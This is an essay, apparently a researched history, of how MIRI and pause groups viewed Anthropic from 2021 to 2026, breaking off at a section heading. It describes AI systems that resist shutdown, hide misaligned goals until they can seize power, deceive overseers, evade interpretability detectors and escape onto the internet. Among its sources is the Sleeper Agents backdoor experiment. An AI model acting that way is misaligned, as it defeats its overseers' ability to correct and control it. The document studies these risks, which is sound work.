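# How MIRI and the pause movement have regarded Anthropic, 2021–2026

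## Anthropic, MIRI and the groups that want AI development stopped

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that makes the Claude models. It is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, and since its founding in 2021 it has presented itself as the one that takes safety most seriously. Many people who fear advanced AI believed this, at least at first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent most of two decades on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. It now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. The pause movement consists of several activist groups that want to pause or stop frontier AI development. Both MIRI and the pause movement want Anthropic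 to stop its frontier development. Whether they think it is better than OpenAI or Google, worse, or much the same is harder to say, and their views have shifted over five years.

### The founding of Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship", and the company said those leaving expected that their new project would probably do more research and less product development. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president.

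Amodei has since been blunter about the break. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he traced it to work in 2019 and 2020 on scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve across the board when developers give them more computation and data. By his account, OpenAI's leaders mostly accepted the finding, but he and his future co-founders did not feel that the leaders took seriously the need to be very careful in building a technology that was going to be so important. Former employees gave Nolan (2026) much the same account in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, adding that the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders with so powerful a technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Amodei.

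Anthropic's first money came largely from people who shared the worry about AI. In May 2021 it raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk (Anthropic, 2021). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Moskovitz was the largest funder of effective altruism, whose followers try to work out from evidence how their money and careers can help others most. They came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Many of Anthropic's early staff came from the same movement. Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, also came from it, and he led the next round. That round raised $580 million when Anthropic had around 40 people. The company had more than 5,000 when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and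 Nolan puts its value at the close of the first day's trading at about $1.76 trillion.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders had to explain why people who feared a technology should build it. Part of their answer was that safety research needs the biggest models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to use large models to show it. It acknowledged that safety-minded research can itself speed up dangerous technology. As a sign of good faith, it pointed out that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and held it back from the public.

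The other part is the race to the top, Anthropic's theory that a careful and successful company makes its rivals compete on safety. Amodei described how it is supposed to work in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024. Anthropic funds a safety practice that earns it nothing. Good researchers join because of it, and Anthropic encourages them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Those companies then adopt the practice, some because they admire it and some because they don't want to look irresponsible. Anthropic has then lost its advantage and must find something new to do. His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Anthropic funded for years with no commercial use before other companies took it up. He gave the Council on Foreign Relations a second example, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties Anthropic's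 further development to safety measures. Anthropic issued it in 2023, and he said the other companies followed within months.

This is Amodei's own account of his competitors' motives, and he is not a neutral witness. Other companies do have interpretability teams and scaling policies, but it is difficult to show how much of that they owe to Anthropic. Even if Amodei is right about both examples, a company can do both while racing as fast as before. Neither example involves a rival training a weaker model or training it later. Someone who wants all the companies to stop could accept his whole account and be no closer to agreeing with him.

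### MIRI and its argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its goal then was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a system to share human values was a separate problem, and the institute turned to that. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, written from 2006 on, grew into the forum LessWrong. By its own account, MIRI had become pessimistic by 2020 about its research, or anyone's, succeeding in time, and after ChatGPT's success it moved much of its effort to informing politicians and the public.

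Four people make most of MIRI's public statements. Yudkowsky is the best known. Nate Soares ran the institute until 2023, when he became president and Malo Bourgon became chief executive. Rob Bensinger works on communications. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title fairly summarizes the institute's view.

MIRI's *The Problem*, posted in February 2025, begins by arguing that AI will not stop at human level. Programs that play Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year, and software has large advantages over brains in speed, memory and how easily its makers can expand it.

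MIRI next claims that an AI that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep steering back towards its target whenever something gets in the way. That is all MIRI means by a goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, pursues winning relentlessly without having any feelings about it. An AI with a goal will do worse at its task if people switch it off or give it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both.

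MIRI thinks developers cannot currently choose an AI's goals, and more hopeful researchers disagree. Developers adjust a neural network until its outputs score well, without writing goals into it, and they mostly cannot tell why the result behaves well in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures that love sugar and fat. MIRI also doubts that testing will help much, because an AI with no chance of seizing power could behave well until it had one, and this would not take great cunning. On this view, developers would find out whether their method worked only once the AI could seize power, when failure would kill them.

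MIRI argues that AI would kill people even if it bore them no malice. Humans need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which have other uses, and they might also build a rival AI. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so do about two hundred years of work every week. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in aggressively and soon.

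The argument depends mostly on the claim that training will produce the wrong goals, and the evidence for that claim is a mix of analogy and early experiments on weak systems. In one of those experiments, described in Anthropic's January 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", researchers gave a model secret instructions in training, and the model kept them hidden during evaluation. MIRI takes this as an early warning. The experiment shows that a hidden aim can get through an evaluation, but the researchers put the aim there on purpose, so it is weaker evidence about whether ordinary training would create one.

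In 2023 Anthropic wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It described a range of possible worlds, from ones where alignment is easy to ones where it is essentially impossible, and did not say which was real. It proposed to find out by working on actual models. If alignment proved essentially impossible, Anthropic would sound the alarm. If it proved nearly so, Anthropic might put its efforts into safety research and into halting AI progress in the meantime. MIRI thinks the evidence is already good enough, and that humanity would probably not survive waiting to see.

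MIRI argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone whether a private company or an army built it, in a democracy or a dictatorship. It explicitly rejects the goal of having the right people build it before the wrong people do, which is one of the most common reasons for wanting a company like Anthropic at the frontier. Because of this argument, MIRI has demanded a shutdown since 2023, meaning an enforced and indefinite worldwide stop to building more powerful general AI.

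### The pause groups

PauseAI, an international organisation of volunteers, makes the largest demand and uses the most conventional methods. It wants a global halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. In an October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) drew the line at systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* relies on protests, lobbying and eventually a treaty, but it also describes a shortcut through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs, so if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. PauseAI attributes the lack of a pause mostly to incentives. It says that people inside the companies tend to understand the risks, but the race pushes them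 to work on capabilities anyway.

PauseAI US asks for nearly the same thing. Holly Elmore founded it after a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a six-month pause. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Institute, she describes a treaty that would pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and developers can proceed safely. The two groups fell out over what some considered a matter of manners and others a matter of morals. In 2026 the international PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American group's leaders. The LessWrong announcement, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, set out a rule that PauseAI will point out harmful actions but will not attack people's character. Several readers who were not fond of Elmore still thought the rule was silly, because actions are about the best evidence of character.

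The remaining groups are smaller and have more specific demands. StopAI wants nobody ever to build human-level general AI, and its members have blocked office doors in protest. Stop the AI Race asks the companies' chief executives for a conditional pause, a public promise to stop if the other leading developers stop too. Ban RSI wants a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A chief executive could agree to a conditional pause immediately and on his own authority, but no company can grant a treaty, which is one reason protesters who agree about the danger can want quite different things from Anthropic.

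### Same demand, same blame, same danger

People sometimes say that MIRI and the pause groups hold all AI companies "equally culpable". This can mean that every developer must stop, that all are equally at fault, or that all are equally likely to cause a catastrophe. A person can believe any one of these without the others.

MIRI makes the same demand of everyone but is more reserved about blame. When the host of Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) asked Bourgon what drives the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, he said he tries hard not to pretend to know what other people are thinking. He added that the companies' lobbying looks like an effort to avoid regulation. *The Problem* calls the whole industry's alignment effort minimal, but the only company it faults by name for neglecting the work is OpenAI, which disbanded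 its superintelligence alignment team. It mentions Anthropic mostly as a source of experiments and worrying forecasts.

Elmore comes much closer to blaming Anthropic as much as the other AI companies. She has written on X that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and she made no exception for Anthropic. A reader who quoted this approvingly on LessWrong still thought that a job at such a company could be reasonable for someone who works almost entirely on safety. Another reader objected to concluding that people are bad because they are doing harm, arguing that it matters whether they know they are doing it. Much of the argument about Anthropic's founders concerns this objection, since they have said for years that they know the risks.

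The claim that Anthropic poses the same danger as other companies is the most ambiguous of the three. MIRI believes that a superintelligence from Anthropic would be as deadly as one from any other company, but that doesn't mean every company is equally likely to build one first. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A researcher who holds that view and wants a worldwide ban would ask the same of Anthropic as of OpenAI, while thinking Anthropic the more dangerous of the two. Someone else at the same protest may want the same ban but think Anthropic is the least bad of the companies.

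### Where the argument took place, and who speaks for whom

Most of this happened in public on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Writers often post the same essay to both. The comments can be more useful than the essay, because MIRI staff, Anthropic employees and even an early investor argue with strangers in them.

Yudkowsky was speaking for himself, not for MIRI, when he wrote on the forum that PauseAI had legitimate reasons for cutting ties with its American namesake. When another reader pressed him, he added that he was not endorsing PauseAI's reasoning paragraph by paragraph. It is harder to separate Elmore's opinions from her organisation's, because readers of the same thread report that she regards her judgments of people as its view. One of them sensibly proposed that organisations should stick to what they can check, such as Anthropic writing one thing in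 its original RSP and later walking it back, and that individuals should say in their own names whom they do not trust.

Several of Anthropic's most vocal critics have never worked at MIRI. Elmore runs her own group, and Adler came from OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, had been a researcher at the company until he resigned that September. Their harsher judgments of Anthropic are their own, though they may agree with much of what Yudkowsky says.

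Much was also said in private and comes out years later, if at all, from people who by then have taken a side. Adler's remark is second-hand and gives no names and no count. Posts on X have a different weakness because they spread without their context. One man whom Elmore had berated for a post that seemed friendly to the AI companies answered that it had been a joke. Another reader looked back at the post, said Elmore had taken it in the most straightforward way, and added that he still did not understand the joke.

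## Early reactions, 2021–2022: people who would rather coordinate

When OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving, there was no new company yet to judge. The LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* began as a link to the announcement, and a reader soon asked what the new project would be. Nobody knew, so readers listed who else was leaving. Chris Olah, known for his work on interpretability, and Jack Clark had announced their departures on Twitter. The blogger Gwern reported four more, and LinkedIn profiles suggested that Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell had also left that winter.

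OpenAI was the only organisation that anyone in the thread judged. One reader wrote that losing Amodei, Olah and Clark made OpenAI's effect on AI risk look worse, and that the biggest remaining uncertainty was what Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher there, would do. Christiano also left. Another reader asked what alignment research OpenAI still had, and learned that Jan Leike had just joined to lead it. Someone who returned to the thread later estimated that nine in ten of the people discussed had ended up at Anthropic.

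Anthropic therefore started with a good deal of goodwill that nobody had decided to give it. If OpenAI looked worse for losing these people, the company that gained them would look better, whatever it planned to do. Anthropic's funders also helped. A commenter on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, an anonymous appeal whose author soon deleted most of it, thought many newcomers to AI safety felt positive about Anthropic by default because of its ties to effective altruism.

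MIRI staff seem to have said little in public about Anthropic's founding. Their first substantial remarks date from early September 2021, when Yudkowsky spent an afternoon answering questions in a private chat room. He had invited the participants, but the software hid their names from him so that they would speak frankly. MIRI published a lightly edited transcript that November.

### What Yudkowsky said in the chat

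The line about Anthropic that people remember comes from a preface Yudkowsky added later. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it impossible won't try. Yudkowsky wrote that at least some of the top people at places like Anthropic and Google's DeepMind seemed to him like people who "would rather coordinate than destroy the world". He advised anyone who felt the same to join forces with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, or with whoever else was in the lead and seemed to prefer not to destroy the world, and not to be too picky about it.

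He was gloomy about what would happen once the technology spread beyond these people. He expected DeepMind to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The system's owner could make it more capable by giving it more computing power, but for a long time nobody would know how to align it well enough to do this safely. DeepMind might hold back. Within about a year somebody else would build or steal such a system, and if it was Anthropic, he could "maybe" see it holding back too. But a year or so later Facebook's AI lab would have one, and so would hobbyists and the intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. Even if the first three owners were sensible, he thought, the fourth would add the computing power anyway, and everyone would die. Careful owners might also see this coming and rush.

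In this story, Anthropic's good character delays the end of the world by about a year but does not prevent it. Yudkowsky still thought the delay was worthwhile.

A participant asked whether the outlook was so bad for technical or social reasons. Yudkowsky said technical. He argued that even perfectly cooperative projects would have only three months to two years before the next developer caught up, which was too little time to align an AI powerful enough to stop that developer. Someone replied that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he had not counted that agreement as a possibility. He had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry, but he didn't think Earth would ever do so.

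In 2021 Yudkowsky was not asking Anthropic, or anyone else, to join a worldwide stop. He was also sceptical of frightening the public about AI. He thought this might delay AI by a few months or a couple of years and lose an enormous amount of goodwill, and that people would then want a government project, which would be far harder to improve than DeepMind. One participant objected that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the opposition had also blocked good uses and driven the work into other countries, so nobody could call it a success for clever campaigners.

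These opinions help explain why Yudkowsky cared so much about what sort of people ran the companies. If a global halt is fantasy and governments would do worse, the remaining hope is that the few people leading the field are decent and talk to each other. MIRI now campaigns for the halt he dismissed in this chat. Anyone who thinks governments can stop every developer has much less reason to care which developer has the most decent staff.

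### Secrecy, and why he did not want to join them

Yudkowsky talked at length about secrecy, describing the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers burn to advance their careers. A result kept inside a company burns very little of it. An announcement burns more, a paper explaining the method burns still more, and publishing the code or the trained model burns the most, with the researcher gaining prestige at each step. He wanted companies, DeepMind above all, to let researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing pay or promotions.

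He thought a company had to do more than keep its secrets from outsiders. If 150 employees all know something, one of them will eventually talk about it over a beer, and when events become frightening, someone whose loyalty is doubtful will copy the files. People working on sensitive projects would have to keep them secret from most of their own colleagues, and they would have to start early. A company that goes quiet only when AGI is obviously near will already have published nearly everything its rivals need, and the next company may be three months behind.

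Yudkowsky had a few ideas that he wanted to test on this basis, with people vetted by him or someone he trusted. When a participant asked which of his conditions Anthropic failed to meet, he said that it looked like a "package deal". If Anthropic let him work with five particular employees on a project sealed off from everyone else, that might be a step in the right direction, but he was not sure it had time for him. He was also not sure it wanted to do anything very different from "stack more layers", the field's half-joking name for making the same kind of neural network bigger. By contrast, he said he might be very interested in working with DeepMind researchers if DeepMind set up such a partition. He had not ruled out Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, though it had yet to show that it could build advanced systems.

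That is a fairly cool assessment of the company, given that he had just listed its leaders among the people worth coordinating with. He thought they would be willing to talk, but he was not much drawn to what they were building.

### Olah's work and the problem of the hidden plot

When a participant asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the AI safety community, he called most of its work fake, pointless or predictable, but named a few exceptions. One was Olah, who had by then helped to found Anthropic. Yudkowsky said Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that by the time it mattered, researchers would be able to show some interesting pattern deep inside the network, but not whether the AI was plotting to kill them. He still considered Olah exceptional for working on a path that led somewhere important. Similarly, he thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong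 but wished there were ten more of him.

Yudkowsky expected even careful people to fail, partly for a reason he illustrated with arithmetic. If developers trained a young AI to expect that two plus two makes five in certain situations, then made it far more capable without training it further, he predicted that it would work out the right answer because its general reasoning ability would override the special exception. He expected training against manipulation to fail in the same way, because developers could punish the manipulation they recognised while the AI was weak, but a much stronger AI would find kinds they did not recognise.

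One anonymous participant was not convinced, arguing that an AI useful enough for complicated work would need deep rather than superficial corrections, and that its faults would show up earlier, in weaker systems, if people paid attention. Yudkowsky answered that a smart enough system would also have reason to hide what it was doing, and neither persuaded the other. The disagreement matters particularly for Anthropic because its approach assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over to far stronger ones.

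Olah described Anthropic's research agendas for pessimistic scenarios as preliminary attempts that he expected to change and grow. He hoped that research into why models generalise as they do would help people spot a model that only pretends to share their aims. Yudkowsky said nobody would be able to solve roughly this problem in time.

Yudkowsky still thought well of some Anthropic employees long after he had given up on the companies coordinating among themselves. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him calling some of them "noticeably better than the pack" and OpenAI's management noticeably worse. He added that these differences didn't matter and that the law should treat them all alike.

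### The verdict on OpenAI's launch

He had been much harsher about OpenAI's founders. In 2021, during a Twitter argument about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch in 2015 had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He said that everything else the people involved had done in their lives, including Elon Musk's work on rockets and electric cars, was a rounding error by comparison. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong thread about the tweet, one reader assumed that Yudkowsky was at least half joking, while another had no doubt that he meant it.

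Yudkowsky thought the harm was to an early spirit of cooperation among the people building advanced AI. His tweet did not explain this, so readers tried to. One argued that OpenAI had turned one leading developer into two, which are much harder to coordinate. The reader also argued that OpenAI had spread the idea that researchers ought to share everything, so a company that wanted to work slowly and quietly in the final stages of development would face pressure to publish, and that it had drawn in money and new competitors by making scaling laws and the GPT method public. The reader admitted that much of this would probably have happened anyway, only later.

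Others doubted that there had been any cooperation to ruin. They argued that a race was always likely because AI research needed little capital compared with nuclear weapons or vaccines, and the advantage to the winner was so large. One person, who described himself as on the margins of the field, had long assumed that nobody even knew who all the competitors were. The reader who had listed the harms also did not see DeepMind as the innocent party, and thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind.

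These arguments seem to apply to Anthropic too. If two leading developers are harder to coordinate than one, three are harder still. Amodei, who now ran Anthropic, had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made him the person most responsible for some of the publications on the list. But Anthropic comes up in the thread only in passing, when a reader explains that a developer could refuse to release GPT-3 to the whole world and still trust DeepMind or Anthropic with it.

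The September chat contains the best clue to why Yudkowsky judged the two companies so differently in 2021. The phrase "open AI" sounded to him like the worst possible strategy, a promise to hand everyone a technology that nobody could control. He said he would be more worried about working with what remained of OpenAI, because many of the people there who understood this had left. So most of what he held against OpenAI was an ideal that Anthropic's founders had abandoned. The tweet did not strictly cover Amodei, who joined OpenAI some months after the launch.

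### The challenge of December 2022

A year later, OpenAI compared favorably with Anthropic on one point, because it had published its plan for alignment. In December 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to praise OpenAI for this, and Bensinger wrote up their message in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. They disagreed with the plan, which was to use AI systems that are not yet well aligned to help align the next ones. Yudkowsky had already argued against this kind of idea in the 2021 chat. He said that people can check small steps they understand, but that he had heard no plausible account of how such checks could justify trusting an output too complicated for anyone to check. He also argued that an untrustworthy superintelligence could fool its human overseers with the explanations it wrote for them. Even so, he and Soares thought it very important that OpenAI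 had a plan and had made it public.

The challenge was for Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same, with each agreeing on a plan, writing it down and announcing it as its own. The plan could have branches for questions the company expected to settle later, and it could leave sensitive details vague, but it had to be much more concrete than building AGI first and then trusting one's own conscientiousness. Bensinger explained that writing a plan down makes a project's members state their crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice that two of them conflict or that the evidence now counts against one.

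Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had any plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed more charitably that individuals at each company had plans, or pieces of plans, but that the organisations had not agreed on any of them. Bensinger said in a footnote that nobody had shown the companies a draft and that he hoped MIRI was completely wrong.

Several commenters thought he should have asked first. One said that asking was easy for him, though most people on the forum could not do it, and that MIRI ought to be more careful than others because its criticisms carry a lot of weight. The commenter expected that both companies had done plenty of strategic thinking even if they had no agreed document. MIRI's side replied that a habit of clearing criticism with its targets scares people off criticising, and that it would happily publicise any correction. When asked for its own plan to solve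 alignment, MIRI admitted that it didn't currently have one, and argued that a plan is most urgent for those trying to build AGI.

One exchange under the challenge nearly reached the question of whether Anthropic should exist. A reader remarked that people who want to cooperate probably shouldn't start for-profit AGI companies on their own initiative, and noted that Anthropic was a for-profit company that had raised $704 million, though the reader would not have called it an AGI company. MIRI's side replied that creating DeepMind and OpenAI had both been bad ideas, but that founding such an organisation is not always wrong, since if it were, humanity should never build AGI. The reply did not mention Anthropic, perhaps out of tact or uncertainty, and it would be a stretch to read the omission as approval.

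This is the clearest evidence of how far MIRI's early goodwill went. At the end of 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares did not believe Anthropic had a plan for alignment, but they still thought its people were worth asking.

### What Anthropic's staff were saying

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the challenge directly. In early 2023 a reader of the LessWrong post *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* asked why, and another was surprised that Anthropic had engaged least of the three companies. Someone guessed that it was keeping quiet after taking so many people from OpenAI.

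The post was the best public substitute for an answer. Miranda, who was deciding whether to join Anthropic's operations team, wrote down what people inside and outside the company had told her. By her account, Anthropic meant to become one of the top developers, with models comparable to OpenAI's and DeepMind's. It needed investors because the best models were expensive, and it was hiring a product team, partly so that more people would test its models for faults and partly to earn money.

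She then worked out what would have to be true for this to make sense. The technical premises are that there is no obviously better route to alignment that avoids the largest models, that AGI will come from something like current deep learning, and that the behaviour of current models tells researchers something about much stronger ones. She added that if the second premise is wrong and AGI comes from an entirely different method, Anthropic's research is less useful but also does less harm, because better language models would not bring AGI any closer.

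The remaining premises are about the company. Its alignment research must gain more time than its competition loses, even if that competition brings AGI months or years sooner. The company must be willing to give up profit, talented recruits or happy investors when safety requires it, and able to change course if a better idea comes along or its leaders see that they have drifted from the mission. A MIRI researcher could have accepted all the technical premises and still rejected the strategy because of these.

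Staff gave her reasons for confidence. The founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, and few people had left the company since. It screened recruits for how seriously they took the risks, and encouraged employees to voice doubts about releases and papers. It had kept its growth to roughly threefold a year, while staff said OpenAI had early on grown eightfold a year. They also argued that OpenAI already intended to go as fast as it could, so a new competitor gave it no extra motive to race and might take some of its customers and investors.

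Readers examined these claims one by one and argued most sharply about the founders' background. Citing Amodei's LinkedIn profile, one commenter pointed out that he had led OpenAI's safety team from 2016 to 2018, but had then directed research and led the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. The commenter thought it was misleading to describe him only as a former head of safety. Another replied that the description was still true, and that Amodei had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early paper. Both were right about the facts, but they disagreed about which job better represented his background.

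Another reader asked what it meant for Anthropic to take doubts seriously, since that could describe a company that changes its strategy or one that only hears objections out until the dissenter gives up. Miranda replied that staff objections had delayed some decisions, but she could not tell whether they had changed the outcomes. She thought the company might change direction if its staff made a credible case against advancing capabilities. Nobody had tested this, and nobody was likely to, because people who take jobs at Anthropic mostly agree with its strategy already.

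A third worry was what one reader called "safetywashing". Good alignment research improves a company's reputation, which attracts recruits and investment that also help it build stronger models faster. A researcher there could therefore do useful work and still make matters worse overall. Others asked what legally kept the investors in check. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders can't successfully sue its directors merely for failing to maximise profit. This allows the directors to put safety first but doesn't require them to.

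Perhaps the most telling question was whether Anthropic would stop competing and help, or "merge-and-assist", if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI. Yudkowsky had said that some of Anthropic's people would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and this would have been a concrete way to coordinate. Anthropic did not answer in the thread.

Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at MIRI, left around this time to do safety research at Anthropic. He thought its strategy was reasonable, though he was quite uncertain about this, and he had no doubt that its capabilities work increased competition between AI companies. He was pessimistic about AI, and he thought pessimists have some reason to favour gambles that could turn out very well or very badly.

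On March 8, 2023, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, and somebody posted the link under Miranda's article as an answer to the questions there. Anthropic did not present it as a reply to MIRI. *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company's motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was writing then because more people had become aware of AI progress. The statement gave MIRI some of what it had asked for, since its range of scenarios amounts to a branching plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) still quoted the passage on the worst scenario, in which Anthropic would push for a halt. It remained much less clear what evidence would convince Anthropic that it was in that scenario.

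On LessWrong, a reader of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought the most important questions were how likely the company was to speed up the race and how bad that would be. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, worried that Anthropic's plan came down to "we are the good guys" (quoted in *Anthropic*, Matuschak's 2023 page of notes on the company). Under that plan, Anthropic would get a seat at the table by building powerful models and then behave better than everyone else there. He did not think this was bound to fail, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he could judge their character only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, Anthropic's disgraced early investor. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was another competitor in an arms race.

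## The position that every developer must stop

Habryka's main doubt about Anthropic was whether he could trust its leaders. MIRI's argument for a worldwide shutdown would apply to the company even if they deserved complete trust, because it is about what a careful developer can do. Yudkowsky had sketched parts of it in the September 2021 chat. He set it out at length in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, which he published with some exasperation after several failed attempts at a better-organised version.

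### Why a careful company would fail too

Engineers usually learn by failing. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, its developers can study their mistakes and try again. Yudkowsky thinks this stops once an AI is capable enough, for example if it could get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for microscopic machines, or build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked. He argues that if an AI like that has the wrong goals, everyone dies, so developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try".

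He thinks alignment is possible in principle. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he expects people would solve it, and with a textbook from a century in the future they might build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would settle for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty is in reducing the risk of killing everyone from near certainty.

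A developer with one try needs a method that works on weak systems and keeps working on the dangerous one, and Yudkowsky thinks nobody has such a method. Developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to hurt them, so the good behaviour they teach it must carry over to a much stronger system in new situations. He expects the AI's abilities to carry over but not its good behaviour, because an AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions and is corrected when they fail, while nothing similar corrects an AI whose goals merely happen to earn good scores on the training examples.

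Looking inside the AI would help less than one might hope. Researchers who found that a medium-strength system was planning to kill them would still not know how to build a strong system that had no such plan. If they kept training the system until their detector stopped finding such plans, they would partly be training it to form plans that the detector missed.

A company with unlimited time might overcome these problems, but Yudkowsky guessed that five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leader ran only weak systems to be safe, it couldn't stop the others. He compares this to building a sponge, which is safe but wouldn't prevent Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. To prevent that, the careful company would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", his term for an action drastic enough to stop every other developer.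 His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it only as a rough measure of the power required. But an AI that powerful could also kill everyone, so its makers would already be on their first critical try.

A careful company can therefore either stay below the dangerous level until somebody less careful overtakes it, or go above that level with a lead of perhaps a year or two. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that making superintelligence safe could very reasonably take at least thirty years. On these numbers, being careful improves the company's chances only a little.

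In 2022 Yudkowsky listed the obvious alternative, that nobody goes above the dangerous level, among the things that would not work. He wrote that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. Within a year he was asking governments for something close to such a stop.

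### Where people have resisted it

The argument assumes that some developer crosses a fairly sharp line and then has a short time to act. In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one reader pointed out that many alignment researchers instead expect AI systems to become dangerous gradually, with no project getting far ahead and plenty of early evidence of misalignment, including smaller disasters. In that case, the better projects have to stay somewhat ahead of the rest and catch other people's failures early until good practices have spread everywhere, and nobody needs to take a single drastic action. Anthropic's race to the top is a theory of how good practices spread, so a company like Anthropic would be doing something useful throughout.

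This seems to me the best objection, and Yudkowsky partly answers it in his list. He expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, because an AI has no reason to consider betraying its makers until it could succeed. He accepts that researchers could deliberately produce such problems early, in weak systems, and that this would help if they foresaw the right problems and found solutions that still worked later. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately deceptive models are attempts to do this. The two sides disagree about how many of the problems such experiments will catch, and Yudkowsky thinks missing one could be fatal. Gradual progress doesn't remove the first critical try, since some system must be the first that could kill everyone, but developers will have practised on systems only slightly weaker.

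Others think the argument is too informal to justify so much confidence. One reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy put the chance of extinction from AI below 20 percent and took MIRI's own figure to be above 80. The reader complained that MIRI relied on analogies and had made no new predictions that anyone could check before extinction. Someone replied that climate scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Another reader pointed out that those scientists also predict the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. A defender of MIRI answered that people knew from watching birds that flight was possible long before they knew what a working aeroplane would look like. That is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, which the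 first reader had not denied, but it gives little reason to think the first superintelligence will have lethal goals.

One reader also brought up Yudkowsky's record, recalling that he had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI and had mocked neural networks, which have since produced most of the progress in AI.

The case for making every developer stop also depends on whether somebody might soon find a way to solve alignment. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack on the problem, and thought they or others might solve it within ten years. The reader drew a comparison with physicists who spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein did without it. In the same thread, a commenter on MIRI's side acknowledged that, without the premise that nobody will solve alignment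 in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention".

The case for a halt may be stronger than that remark suggests. Another participant, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI was probably overconfident about how hard alignment is, but still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause.

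### 2022: companies that might hold back

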